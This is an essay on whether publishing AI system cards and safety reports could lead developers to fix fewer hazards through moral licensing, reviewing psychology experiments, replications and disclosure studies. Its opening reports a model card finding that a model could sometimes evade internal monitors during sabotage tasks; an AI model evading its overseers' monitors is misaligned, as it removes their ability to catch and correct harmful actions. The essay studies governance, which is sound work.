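# Can publishing safety documentation license riskier AI deployment?

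## What would it mean for a safety document to license a risky release?

AI developers test large models before releasing them, and many publish an account of the results. These accounts describe hazards, meaning identified ways a model could cause harm, and some hazards remain when the model is released. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, OpenAI reported that its new model could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to carry out certain sabotage tasks. OpenAI released the model the same day with extra monitoring and wrote that it was still investigating.

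Publishing a finding like that invites criticism, which gives a developer a reason to fix the problem first. It might also make the people involved feel that they have already acted responsibly, so they worry less about the remaining hazard. Psychologists call this second effect moral licensing, which means behaving worse than one otherwise would because of an earlier good act. No study has tested for it in AI release decisions. The argument that it occurs there relies on analogy with experiments in other settings and with the history of safety paperwork in older industries.

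### The documents and the people who decide

The oldest of the documents is the model card, a structured record of a model's intended uses, test results and limits. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed that developers attach a card of one or two pages to every model they release. Until then, people had mostly discovered a model's errors by using it. Joy Buolamwini, an MIT graduate student, found that commercial face-recognition systems failed to detect her face, and she later showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. In a card, the developer would state what the model was built for, which uses to avoid and how well it performed for different groups of people, and would end with ethical considerations and caveats. The paper included two sample cards, one for a detector of smiling faces and one for a detector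 of toxic comments. Mitchell and colleagues intended the cards mostly for people who choose, regulate or live with a model that someone else made.

A system card is broader and covers a major model's capabilities, hazards, safety tests and safeguards. Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprints of Trust*, credit Meta with formalising the idea, on the argument that risk arises in the whole product and not in the model alone. Meta's own cards mostly explained to ordinary users how Facebook and Instagram rank what they see. At OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic, the system card became a long report that accompanies a release and gives the company's grounds for it. Samadi (2026), in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, traces this form back to OpenAI's card for GPT-4 and puts Anthropic's card for Claude 4 at 124 pages. By June 2026 Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 ran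 to 319 pages, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next versions, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, has more than 200. The terms are still used inconsistently. Another LessWrong review, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, calls the 2026 *System Card* a "model card", and Google splits the same kind of material between a short model card and a separate safety report.

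The cards rest on safety frameworks, which are developers' published rules on which test results require which safeguards, or a halt. Anthropic (2026) dates the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to September 2023. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity and in AI self-improvement, and sets two levels for each. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys it. A model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development, and OpenAI's rule is to halt further development until it has specified what they should be. In May, OpenAI (2026) described this framework as still the foundation of its approach, alongside a new document on legal duties in California and the European Union. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling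 Policy* (2026) is less binding on the company than earlier versions. It separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic does not promise to meet the industry standard alone.

The same policy requires Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months, whether or not it releases a new model. Each report covers all of Anthropic's public models, along with the company's threat models and safeguards. These reports grew out of narrower ones on the risk that a model might sabotage its users or its developer, such as the one Anthropic published in February 2026 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each risk report, Anthropic must explain whether it believes the benefits justify the risks, and if so why.

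The people who write these documents generally don't decide whether to release a model. At Anthropic, subject-matter experts draft the risk report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then approve it and decide on deployment. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a second oversight body, normally learn of the decision afterwards. They have to approve a decision to go ahead only when it relies heavily on comparison with the risks that other developers' models already pose. At OpenAI, staff compile internal reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders. The group makes a recommendation, which top management accepts or rejects. Who carries out the assessments beneath that group has been disputed since August 2026, when the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had split its preparedness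 work among existing teams. In a statement to TNW, a spokesperson denied that the company had disbanded the preparedness team (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026).

Publishing a system card comes too late to influence the launch decision that the card describes. Anthropic tests successive snapshots of a model during training and determines its risk level from the version it intends to release. It runs most of the tests itself, outside testers contribute to the launch decision, and the system card comes out with the model. For Astra, OpenAI described the cybersecurity risk before launch in *Path to Astra*, promised fuller results in the card at launch, and then corrected or extended the card on three dates later that month. Any licensing effect on the launch decision would therefore have to come from drafting the card and from everyone knowing that it will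 be published. After publication, the card could still affect whether the developer fixes problems left unfixed at launch and how it treats the next model.

### Licensing as a claim about fixes

Psychologists describe moral licensing in two versions. In the "moral credits" version, good acts build up a balance that later bad acts draw down. For example, a team that has been candid about nine hazards feels entitled to ignore the tenth. In the "moral credentials" version, the good act changes how a later doubtful one looks. Shipping with a known flaw seems reckless at a secretive company but like an honest trade-off at one that is about to publish 200 pages of test results. In the opposite pattern, moral consistency, one good act makes another more likely. A researcher who has written an honest page about a hazard may come to see herself as careful and fix it. Laboratory experiments have found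 both licensing and consistency, but researchers disagree about how well the licensing results replicate.

For AI releases, the hypothesis needs to be stated so that evidence could contradict it. Of the hazards a developer has already found and written down internally, a proportion *p*₁ will ship unfixed if the developer expects to publish them, and a proportion *p*₀ will ship unfixed if it expects to keep them private. A hazard counts as fixed if a mitigation (a change to the model, its safeguards or its release) has brought it below a level chosen in advance, or if the developer holds the model back until one does. The test is to measure *p*₁ − *p*₀. Licensing raises this difference, while outside scrutiny lowers it because customers, journalists and regulators will read about any hazards the developer left unfixed.

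Here is an invented example. A developer knows of 100 hazards and, if it expects to publish nothing, fixes 40 of them. Now suppose it expects to publish all 100. The prospect of scrutiny leads it to fix 15 more. Licensing leads it to drop 6 fixes that it would otherwise have made. It ends up fixing 40 + 15 − 6 = 49:

*p*₀ = 0.60, *p*₁ = 0.51, and *p*₁ − *p*₀ = 0.06 − 0.15 = −0.09.

In this example, publication reduces risk even though licensing occurs. Licensing leads teams to drop 6 fixes, but scrutiny adds 15, leaving nine fewer unfixed hazards. An observer who saw only the totals could miss the licensing, and one who interviewed only the teams behind the dropped fixes could wrongly conclude that publication does harm. Publication reduces the total number of fixes only if scrutiny adds fewer than licensing removes. If scrutiny had added 4 fixes instead of 15, the developer would have fixed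 38 hazards, two fewer than without publication.

Counting fixes also weights every hazard equally. Suppose each of the 6 dropped fixes would have prevented three times as much harm as each of the 15 extra fixes. Publication would then prevent 15 units of harm but allow 18, making things worse even though the number of fixes rose. This is plausible because scrutiny probably works best on problems that outsiders can understand and check, and those need not be the most dangerous ones.

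The comparison has three limits. It covers only known hazards, and a developer that expects to publish everything might look less hard for them. It also assumes that published and private hazards are alike, but a developer free to choose will tend to publish those that are mild or already dealt with. Finally, it measures the effect of publishing a hazard, not the effect of writing it down. Winecoff and Bogen (2024), in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, insist on this distinction because a complete internal record may never reach the public. They also suggest that producing a record could itself change how much mitigation staff decide is enough. If writing a hazard down privately already gives people a sense of having acted, that sense affects both *p*₁ and *p*₀ and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. Detecting it would require a third group of hazards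 that the developer knows about but has not formally recorded.

Experiments on licensing report an effect size, written *d* or *g*, and almost never count fixed hazards. The effect size is the difference between two groups' averages measured in standard deviations, so a study of charitable donations can be compared with a study of cheating. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The licensing part of the invented example, a rise from 60 to 66 unfixed hazards in 100, is an effect size of about 0.12. A study would need roughly 1,000 independent hazards in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference that small by the usual statistical standard. This is one reason to doubt that reading system cards will settle the question.

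Publication bias, in which positive results are published more often than null ones, also distorts small effects the most. If twenty laboratories test an effect that does not exist, about one will get a "significant" result by chance, and if only that one publishes, the literature shows an effect. Even when an effect is real, a small study reaches significance only if chance inflates its estimate, so the average of the published studies is too high.

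### Four things that look like licensing

Documentation can replace mitigation for reasons unrelated to anyone's moral self-image. "Substitution" is the neutral term for this outcome, whatever its cause.

The most mundane cause is that documentation takes time away from fixing hazards. A 200-page card often has to be written against a launch deadline, and the people who understand a hazard well enough to describe it are likely to be the people who could fix it. Winecoff and Bogen, who reviewed 22 empirical studies of AI documentation, list insufficient resources among the recurring obstacles to doing it well. An experiment could distinguish lost time from licensing by giving some teams separate writers and extra weeks without changing the publication plan. If their fix rate recovered, lost time was the cause. Licensing would persist despite the extra help, because the team would still get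 credit for its candour. An equally long private report would take just as many hours, so lost time by itself leaves *p*₁ and *p*₀ about equal.

Developers may also leave hazards unfixed because they believe a warned user carries the risk. Mitchell and colleagues based the out-of-scope uses section of model cards on warning labels for food and toys, and one of their sample warnings is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (a token is a word or a piece of one). Sidhpurwala and colleagues go further and want a "scope" field that would exclude known issues the producer has no intention or ability to resolve. This is sensible for some flaws, because a user who has read the warning can stop giving the model short texts. But reading a system card doesn't protect anyone from a stranger who uses the model to break into a hospital's network. If developers fix fewer hazards because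 they think they have passed on the responsibility, the shortfall should be limited to hazards that readers can avoid, whereas licensing would also reduce fixes for the others.

Image-making is harder to distinguish from licensing, because it too involves a good deed followed by a bad one. In image-making, a company decides to release a hazardous system and then commissions a reassuring document as cover, whereas a licensed team means what it writes and lets its standards slip without noticing. Dated minutes in which managers settle the release first and then discuss how the press will receive the document point to image-making. So does a shortfall that depends on whether outsiders will see the document. A shortfall that also follows candid but confidential reports is better evidence of licensing, since a report no outsider will see is useless as cover.

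A developer may also judge, openly and with reasons, that the benefits of release exceed the remaining risk. Under Anthropic's policy, every risk report should include this judgement, and OpenAI's framework commits the company to publishing its reasoning for major deployments. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that a risk report lets Anthropic signal that risk across the industry is unacceptably high even while it decides to proceed. Releasing a system with a known hazard on the basis of such a judgement is not evidence of licensing, and it is not substitution either, provided the developer would have made the same choice with nothing to publish.

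A licensed team would also write down reasons for release and believe them, so reading the reasons cannot show whether licensing occurred. A better check is to give the same test results and estimate of benefits to a second group, with equal expertise and no part in writing the document, and ask whether it would release the model. If it would, the judgement does not depend on having written the document. If it repeatedly asks for fixes that the first group waived, something has made the first group less strict, possibly licensing or commercial pressure. To separate those two, the second group would need the same commercial stake in the launch. Anthropic's policy provides for outside reviewers who publish their disagreements with a risk report, but it requires them only when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks, or when a heavily redacted report covers a model past the threshold for automating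 AI research. Those reviewers also start from the finished report, so they assess Anthropic's stated reasoning rather than make the release decision afresh.

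## Does doing good make people behave worse afterwards, and does the finding replicate?

Most of the evidence for moral licensing comes from short experiments. People do something good, then face a choice in which they could behave badly, and researchers compare them with a control group that did something neutral first. Early experiments found effects large enough to detect with a few dozen students. Larger and stricter replications mostly found no effect, and researchers now disagree about whether licensing appears only when somebody is watching. Experiments on disclosure and in workplaces are somewhat closer to an AI developer's situation.

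### The founding experiments

The modern literature begins with *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice* (Monin and Miller, 2001). In its second study, 132 Princeton undergraduates made two imaginary hiring decisions. They first chose one of five applicants for a starting job at a consulting firm, based on a photograph, name, college, major and grade average. One applicant was designed to be the obvious choice, with an economics degree from a prestigious college and the best grades. This applicant was a white woman or a black man for students in the "credentials" group, and a white man for the control group. The other four applicants were always white men. More than 83% of the students picked the strongest applicant, so most of the credentials group had just hired a woman or a black man, whereas the control group could choose only white men.

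After three filler questions, the students made the decision that Monin and Miller wanted to measure. Half imagined running a small cement company that needed someone to bargain with foremen on building sites, and rated whether the job suited one sex better than the other. The other half imagined being police chief in an all-white town, where officers told racist jokes and a black patrolman had quit within a year, and rated whether a job as an officer there suited one ethnicity better. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant no preference and higher numbers favoured a man or a white officer, the credentials group averaged 4.8 and the control group 4.4, an effect size of roughly 0.44. The gap widened when Monin and Miller dropped the 22 students who had not picked the star, with averages of 4.9 and 4.3.

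Both averages are close to the midpoint, and the scenarios gave students a respectable reason to prefer a white man, so the experiment measured willingness to say something awkward more than readiness to do harm. The good deed was also slight, because hiring the best-qualified applicant reveals almost nothing about the chooser's attitudes. Monin and Miller pointed this out, noting that rejecting her would have been self-defeating. They argued that credentials only remove the discomfort of voicing a preference people already have, rather than making them want to discriminate. If so, licensing should matter most where people already have a strong reason to take the doubtful option, as a team does when its launch date is close.

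The students had answered anonymously and in writing, which suggests that they were reassuring themselves more than trying to impress others. A third study tested this by having one experimenter run the consulting-firm task and another then present the police scenario as his own questionnaire. Students who believed that the second experimenter didn't know their earlier choice still averaged 4.8, compared with 4.9 when one experimenter ran both tasks and 4.2 without credentials. Monin and Miller concluded that credentials can work even when the audience doesn't know about them. However, the study had only 30 participants, nine of them in the group with two experimenters.

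Sachdeva, Iliev and Medin (2009) tested the idea outside prejudice. They told students it was a handwriting study and had them copy out nine words, then use them in a short story about themselves. The words were flattering (such as "caring") for one group, unflattering (such as "greedy") for another, and neutral (such as "book") for a control group. In one experiment, the students could then pledge money to charity. In another, they imagined managing a factory that had agreed with its competitors to run costly pollution filters 60% of the time, and said how much they would actually run them. Students who had written about their good traits pledged less and said they would run the filters less. Blanken, van de Ven and colleagues (2014), in *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect*, put the effect sizes in these experiments at 0.62 and 0.59 relative to the neutral group. But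 each group had only 14 to 17 students, and both confidence intervals (the range of true effects that fit the data) included zero.

### Credits, credentials and consistency

Sachdeva and colleagues explained their results by moral credits. In their account, people keep their sense of their own goodness near a comfortable level, so after a bad deed they also look for a way to make up for it, which researchers call "moral cleansing". Monin and Miller explained their results by moral credentials.

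*Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) explains how the two theories differ on which good deeds excuse which bad ones. Under the credits theory, a good deed can offset a later bad one, even an unrelated one, so an afternoon of volunteering could excuse cheating in a game. Credits should fail only when the bad act is blatant and of the same kind as the good one, because the person then looks hypocritical. Credentials work only when the good deed is relevant to the later act and the later act is open to interpretation. Having hired a woman can make a doubtful decision about another woman look less sexist, but it cannot change how stealing looks. Both mechanisms could operate at once.

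A system card could license a release under either theory. The conditions for credentials are present because disclosing a hazard and fixing it both concern safety, and reasonable people often disagree about whether a remaining hazard is acceptable. That ambiguity also keeps a release from looking blatantly hypocritical, so credits could apply too.

Older research points the other way. In "foot-in-the-door" experiments, which date from the 1960s, people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. In one study cited by Ferguson and colleagues (Foss and Dempsey, 1979), people who had agreed to help promote a blood drive were more willing to sign up to give blood. The usual explanation is that people infer their own character from what they do and then act in keeping with it. The moral credentials account also assumes that people think better of themselves after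 a good deed, but it predicts that they will then be more likely to behave worse.

Researchers have therefore looked for what determines whether a good deed leads to licensing or consistency. Mullen and Monin (2016) reviewed the literature in *Consistency Versus Licensing Effects of Past Moral Behavior* and concluded that people tend towards consistency when they think abstractly about how a good deed expresses their values. They tend towards licensing when they think concretely about what they have accomplished, provided the next act does not blatantly threaten an identity they cherish. Similarly, people may ease off if they see a good deed as progress towards a goal, but keep going if they see it as a sign of commitment. Licensing is also supposed to be more likely when the deed required no sacrifice, perhaps because people learn more about themselves from deeds that did, and so stay consistent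 with them.

These conditions conflict for system cards. A 200-page card takes a lot of work to produce, which favours consistency. But it also records a long list of completed tests, and a team working through that list is probably thinking about what it has finished and how much remains before launch, which favours licensing.

The evidence for the conditions is weak. Mullen and Monin found almost no studies that showed both significant licensing under one condition and significant consistency under another. Many experiments also had no neutral group and only compared people who recalled a good deed with people who recalled a bad one. If the first group then gives less to charity, the good deed may have licensed them to give less, or guilt may have made the second group give more.

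People may also seek moral credentials because they expect to need them. In the experiments in *The strategic pursuit of moral credentials* (Merritt, Effron and colleagues, 2012), participants who expected to turn down a black job candidate, or to take a test that might reveal racial bias, first tried to show that they were not racist. This makes it even harder to distinguish licensing from image-making, because people who expect a questionable release may want to publish a candid document first.

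### The first replications

Blanken and colleagues obtained Sachdeva's original questionnaire and repeated the charity experiment with 105 Dutch students and the factory experiment with 150. Neither found licensing, though each had a 95% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. The team then ran both measures online with 940 Americans, which gave the same chance of detecting an effect of 0.26, and again found no licensing. People who had written about their bad traits offered more to charity, which is moral cleansing, but did not run the factory's imaginary filters longer. Pooling the three replications with Sachdeva's two experiments gave a licensing effect of 0.07, with a confidence interval from −0.20 to 0.35.

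The replications may have failed because the writing exercise made few people feel virtuous. Between 44% and 56% of participants in each replication did not follow the instructions. Some wrote about a kind friend, for instance, or denied having the trait. But licensing did not appear among those who followed the instructions either. Ferguson and colleagues note that Aquino and colleagues (2009) used the same exercise and found the opposite effect, with people behaving more generously afterwards.

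The evidence looked stronger across the literature as a whole. *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) pooled 91 studies with 7,397 participants and found a weighted average effect of *d* = 0.31. It also found larger effects in published studies than in unpublished ones, a sign of publication bias. The studies averaged about 81 people each. An experiment with two groups of 40 has less than a one-in-three chance of detecting a true effect of 0.31, so most results in a literature of such experiments should be null. An 80% chance would require about 330 people in total.

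The largest single test was a replication of Monin and Miller's first study in Many Labs 3 (Ebersole and colleagues, 2016), which repeated well-known experiments at many sites. In the original study, students judged insulting statements about either "most" women, which are easy to reject, or "some" women, which are harder to reject, and then answered the cement-company question. Men given the "most" statements were more willing to say that the job suited a man. Women's answers hardly differed between the groups.

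*Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?* (Kuper and Bott, 2019) reports that Many Labs 3 found a licensing effect of *d* = 0.15 among 3,134 participants. Ferguson and colleagues compare this with an original effect of 0.87. That comparison may exaggerate the drop, because 0.87 is close to the effect calculated from Monin and Miller's figures for the men alone.

Whether the replication succeeded depends on which result it was meant to reproduce. In *Be careful what you wish for*, a reply to Ebersole and colleagues, Monin (2016) objected that the theory had never predicted the result they failed to reproduce, a difference between men and women. The theory predicted only that credentials would make people in general more willing to voice the preference, and the replication found a small effect of that kind.

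### Correcting for unpublished studies

Kuper and Bott set out to estimate how much of the average effect would remain after correcting for publication bias. They used data from a second meta-analysis, Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch's *Moral licensing* (2017), which had found an effect of 0.32. *Moral licensing* had included one experiment twice, with effects of 3.2 and 3.5. The true figure was about 0.5, but the experiment's original paper had reported standard errors as standard deviations. After Kuper and Bott corrected this and merged results from the same participants, 76 effects remained, with an average of 0.27.

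They then applied two corrections. One of them, called PET-PEESE, relies on the fact that publication bias inflates the results of small studies more than those of large ones. The method fits a line relating each study's effect to its standard error, a measure of imprecision that shrinks as the sample grows. For moral licensing the line was

expected *d* = −0.05 + 1.36 × standard error.

A study with 32 people in each group has a standard error of about 0.25, so the line predicts an effect of 0.29. With 800 people in each group, the standard error is about 0.05 and the predicted effect is 0.02. The corrected estimate is the effect the line predicts for a perfectly precise study, with a standard error of zero. It is −0.05, with a confidence interval from −0.26 to 0.16.

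The other correction, a selection model, estimates the average true effect, how much true effects vary between studies, and how likely a non-significant result is to be available compared with a significant one. It put the average effect at *d* = 0.18, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.29.

The methods give different answers because they rely on different signs that studies are missing. PET-PEESE attributes the entire link between small samples and large effects to bias. But some of that link could arise because researchers who correctly expect a large effect can recruit fewer people, in which case the method overcorrects. Kuper and Bott thought this unlikely here, because nobody knows what makes licensing stronger or weaker, so researchers could not have chosen their sample sizes accordingly.

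The selection model instead estimates publication bias from a shortage of results that fall short of the significance threshold. It corrects too little if near misses also get published, as they did in this literature, where several papers treated "marginally significant" results as support. When Kuper and Bott moved the threshold to allow for near misses, the estimate fell to about 0.05 or lower. They tried this only after seeing that the two methods disagreed, so the result is only suggestive. The model also works less well when the analyst has to average several outcomes from one experiment, because the original researchers may have decided to publish based on just one of them.

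Both intervals contain effects from 0.06 to 0.16, including the 0.15 from Many Labs 3. Kuper and Bott concluded that the average licensing effect is very small, and they could not rule out that it is zero.

### Newer and stricter tests

Ferguson and colleagues raised a different objection to the earlier meta-analyses, which had included only experiments where researchers predicted licensing and left out experiments with the same basic design where researchers expected consistency. Ferguson's team combined both kinds, covering 217 effects and 31,242 participants. They found reliable consistency (*g* = 0.44) in foot-in-the-door experiments that used charitable or helpful requests. They found reliable licensing (*g* = 0.25) only where researchers had measured bad behaviour, such as cheating, and not where they had measured a shortfall in good behaviour, such as smaller donations.

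Ferguson and colleagues had expected licensing mainly in failures to do good, which they treated as more ambiguous than harmful acts because people tend to judge them more leniently. They concluded that no current theory readily explains the pattern they found instead. It is also unclear which part of the result would apply to an AI developer, because leaving a hazard unfixed is an omission and releasing the model is an act.

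In *Licensing via Credentials*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) reran Monin and Miller's second study, the one with the consulting firm, the cement company and the police force, and analysed responses from 932 Americans recruited online. Reviewers had approved the plan before any data existed, according to *Revisiting moral licensing*, PCI RR's record of the peer review. Approval in advance makes it hard to leave a null result unpublished or to choose a more favourable analysis afterwards.

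In the police scenario, the effect was close to zero, between 0.02 and 0.08 depending on which participants the researchers included. In the cement-company scenario, it was reversed, at −0.38 to −0.50. People who had been able to hire a woman were *less* willing to say that the next job suited a man. Attitudes to women on building sites have presumably changed since 2001, but that would explain a missing effect better than a reversed one. The credentials theory also requires credentials to work better when the good deed and the doubtful act belong to the same domain, but Xiao and colleagues found no sign of this.

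A single replication may happen to test an unrepresentative experiment, so Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues audited a random sample of experiments from the literature (*Moral Licensing*, slides, 2024). They started with 224 articles and kept about 110 experiments that tried to induce licensing and could run online. Twenty-two doctoral students each repeated one, and a second student checked the work. They registered their methods in advance and aimed for samples 2.5 times the original size. Because some experiments tested two conditions, the audit covered 25 findings.

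| Result | Original studies | Replications |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | 73% | 8% |
| Consistency | 4% | 20% |
| No significant effect | 24% | 72% |

The 8% represents two findings, one of which was only marginally significant. If neither licensing nor consistency existed, chance would produce about 0.6 significant results in each direction among 25 tests, so one clear case of licensing is unremarkable. The five cases of consistency are harder to attribute to chance, and they all concerned environmental behaviour or giving to charity.

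The original studies were also too small to support their claims. The typical study had a 59% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it reported, and an 11% chance of detecting one as large as the replications found. Studies with so little power would be unlikely to reach a 73% success rate unless null results went unreported or researchers were flexible in their analyses.

The audit is better at ruling out large effects than small ones. A replication of an 80-participant study would have 200 participants, and would detect a true effect of 0.15 less than one time in five. Donnelly and colleagues therefore allow that licensing may exist but be much weaker than the original studies suggested, or that many of the original findings may have been false positives. The replications went in the same direction as the originals 64% of the time, which gives some support to the first explanation.

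### Does licensing need an audience?

Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, offered a possible explanation for the early successes and the later failures to replicate. They argued that licensing depends on reputation. Building a good reputation takes more effort than keeping one, so a person whose good deed has impressed others can behave slightly worse afterwards without losing that reputation. On this account, psychologists removed the audience that licensing depends on when they moved many of their experiments online, where participants sit alone at a computer.

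To test the idea, Rotella and colleagues collected 115 experiments with 21,770 participants, and coders rated how much of the participants' behavior other people could see. They then corrected for publication bias by averaging the results of 36 statistical models that make different assumptions about that bias.

| Observation | Effects | Participants | Average *g* | *g* after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
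| None | 70 | 15,313 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| Others present, or unclear | 38 | 3,138 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| Direct | 11 | 546 | 0.65 | 0.51 |

When participants were directly observed, the data were about nine times more probable if licensing exists than if it does not. When they were not observed, the data were about nine times more probable if licensing does not exist. Location showed a similar pattern before correction, with an average effect of 0.30 in person and 0.09 online. It made no detectable difference whether the later act was ambiguous or whether it was in the same domain as the good deed, so this analysis supports the credentials theory no more than Xiao's replication did.

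Donnelly's audit is consistent with these results. It excluded every experiment that could not run online, so its findings apply almost entirely to people whom nobody was watching, and Rotella and colleagues also found no effect for that group. Xiao's replication ran online too. The disagreement is about the 546 people who acted under direct observation.

Those 546 people provide weak evidence for an effect of 0.51 because the experiments they took part in averaged only about 50 participants. With 25 people in each of two groups, a result has to reach about 0.57 to be significant, so if only significant results were published, their average would be above 0.57 even with no true effect. The uncorrected average was 0.65. It is hard to correct for this statistically with only 11 effects, nearly all from small studies, and the interval around the corrected estimate runs from 0.00 to 0.79. Rotella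 and colleagues ran six further analyses with different assumptions, of which five still favoured an effect and one gave weak evidence against it.

The comparison is also correlational, so experiments that had an audience may differ from the rest in other ways. Direct observation still predicted larger effects after Rotella and colleagues controlled for publication status and whether the experiment ran online. But they could not code 35 studies for observation, and they did not rate the quality of the studies.

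The founding experiments also pose a problem for the reputation theory. Monin and Miller found licensing in anonymous written answers, and again when the second experimenter did not know about the good deed, which is odd if licensing needs an audience. Those students did hand their answers to a person in the room, which may have been audience enough, and nine people are too few to settle the point. Sachdeva's experiments are harder for the theory to explain. Blanken and colleagues repeated them in a laboratory with almost the same materials, and the only difference they knew of was the country. The original effects of about 0.6 still disappeared, which a move online cannot explain. The reputation theory may be correct, but accepting it means treating some of the best-known evidence for licensing as chance results.

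Experiments that directly varied whether acts were public or private have produced conflicting results. Ferguson and colleagues cite two. In the one by Kristofferson and colleagues (2014), licensing appeared only when both the good deed and the later act were public, while a private good deed led people to act consistently with it. In the one by Greene and Low (2014), licensing appeared only when the later misdeed was private.

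A decisive experiment is feasible. It would randomly assign people to do a good deed or a neutral one, and to be watched or left alone, with the same observer throughout for those being watched. If the licensing effect is 0.5 standard deviations with an audience and zero without one, about 500 people would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the true difference is 0.2, the experiment would need more than 3,000 people for the same chance.

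People who write system cards always have an audience, inside the company and outside it, so Rotella's small observed group is a better guide to their behavior than the much larger group of anonymous volunteers. Under the reputation theory, Rotella and colleagues expect people to behave worse only to the extent that their reputations will survive it, and they remark that nobody will steal a car after giving to charity. A developer behaving this way would keep fixing the hazards that readers were likely to notice and put less effort into the obscure ones.

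### From effect sizes to choices

An effect size in standard deviations is hard to picture, but a simple model turns it into a number of people. Suppose that everyone has some inclination to take the worse of two options, that inclinations follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), and that people take the worse option when their inclination passes a fixed threshold. Without any good deed beforehand, 30% do so. Licensing of size *g* moves the whole curve towards the threshold by *g* standard deviations, and the new share is

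Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.30) + *g*),

where Φ(*x*) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*.

Rotella and colleagues report that Ferguson's data give an average licensing effect of 0.11 when the foot-in-the-door experiments are excluded. In the model, an effect of that size raises the share of people who choose badly from 30% to about 34%. The 2015 meta-analysis by Blanken and colleagues found an effect of 0.31, which raises the share to about 42%. Rotella and colleagues also estimated an effect of 0.51 for people who were observed, which raises it to about 49%, and −0.01 for people who were not, which leaves it at 30%.

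These figures are only an illustration, because no experiment has measured the 30% or the threshold for decisions about releasing an AI model. How alarming an effect looks also depends on the starting share. If only 5% of people would otherwise have chosen badly, an effect of 0.51 raises the share to about 13%. The rise is 8 percentage points instead of 19, but the number of bad choices more than doubles.

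## Do people who disclose a problem then act less carefully?

Few of the licensing experiments involve disclosure. Another group of experiments is closer to a developer's situation, because participants disclose a conflict of interest and researchers measure how honestly they then behave. An adviser has a conflict of interest when they would earn more by giving bad advice than good advice, as might a doctor who prescribes a drug and also consults for its maker. The usual remedy is to require the adviser to disclose the conflict so that the client can discount the advice.

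In several experiments, disclosing a problem made advisers less honest. One of those results has held up in a direct replication, which is true of few findings on moral licensing. In other experiments, disclosure made no difference or improved conduct. All of these experiments were about advice, and in none of them could participants disclose a hazard and then decide whether to fix it.

### Coin jars and house prices

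Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published the best-known of these experiments in 2005, and Cain's doctoral thesis, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes it in full. They split 147 students into advisers and estimators. In each of six rounds, advisers closely examined a jar of coins, which they knew held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value. An experimenter shuffled the suggestions and gave one to each estimator, who then saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and guessed its value.

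Estimators earned up to $5 for an accurate guess. Some advisers earned money on the same terms. The others had a conflict of interest, because they earned more when the estimator guessed too high, up to $5.50 for a guess more than $5 above the true value. In one group, the estimator could read about this conflict in large bold type under the adviser's suggestion, while in another the conflict was not disclosed. Every adviser also gave a private estimate, with a bonus for accuracy, so the researchers could compare what advisers believed with what they told the estimator.

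The jars held $18.16 on average.

| | Aligned pay | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's own estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Estimator's average error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Advisers who disclosed their conflict of interest exaggerated more than twice as much as those who didn't. Cain's figures give an effect size of about 0.7, but with only 43 conflicted advisers, they are consistent with anything from about 0.1 to 1.3. Estimators discounted the advice by about $2.50 more after the warning, but this didn't offset the $4 rise in the advisers' suggestions.

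The jars were a poor choice for measuring harm to estimators, because people undervalue coins in a jar. Even advisers with aligned pay privately put the average at $15.62. A little exaggeration therefore brought the advice closer to the truth, so a hidden conflict did estimators no harm, and discounting the advice could take them further from the right answer. The effect on advisers doesn't have this problem, because it is measured against their own estimates.

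Cain, Loewenstein and Moore avoided the problem in a second study, in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Each adviser kept the same partner for all four rounds and wrote out any disclosure by hand. Advisers exaggerated their own estimates by an average of $31,351 when their conflict was hidden and $51,562 when it was disclosed. The effect size is about 0.45, with an interval that starts at roughly zero. With disclosure, estimators' pay fell from $1.37 to $0.87 per house. Advisers with aligned pay gave nearly the same advice whether or not they disclosed how they were paid, so disclosure made a difference only to advisers with a reason to mislead.

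### Why a warning might make advice worse

One of Cain's two explanations is moral licensing. Advisers usually avoid misleading people because it makes them feel guilty, but they feel less guilty once the other person "has been warned". Church and Kuang (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, compare this to poker, where players accept bluffing because they all know the rules.

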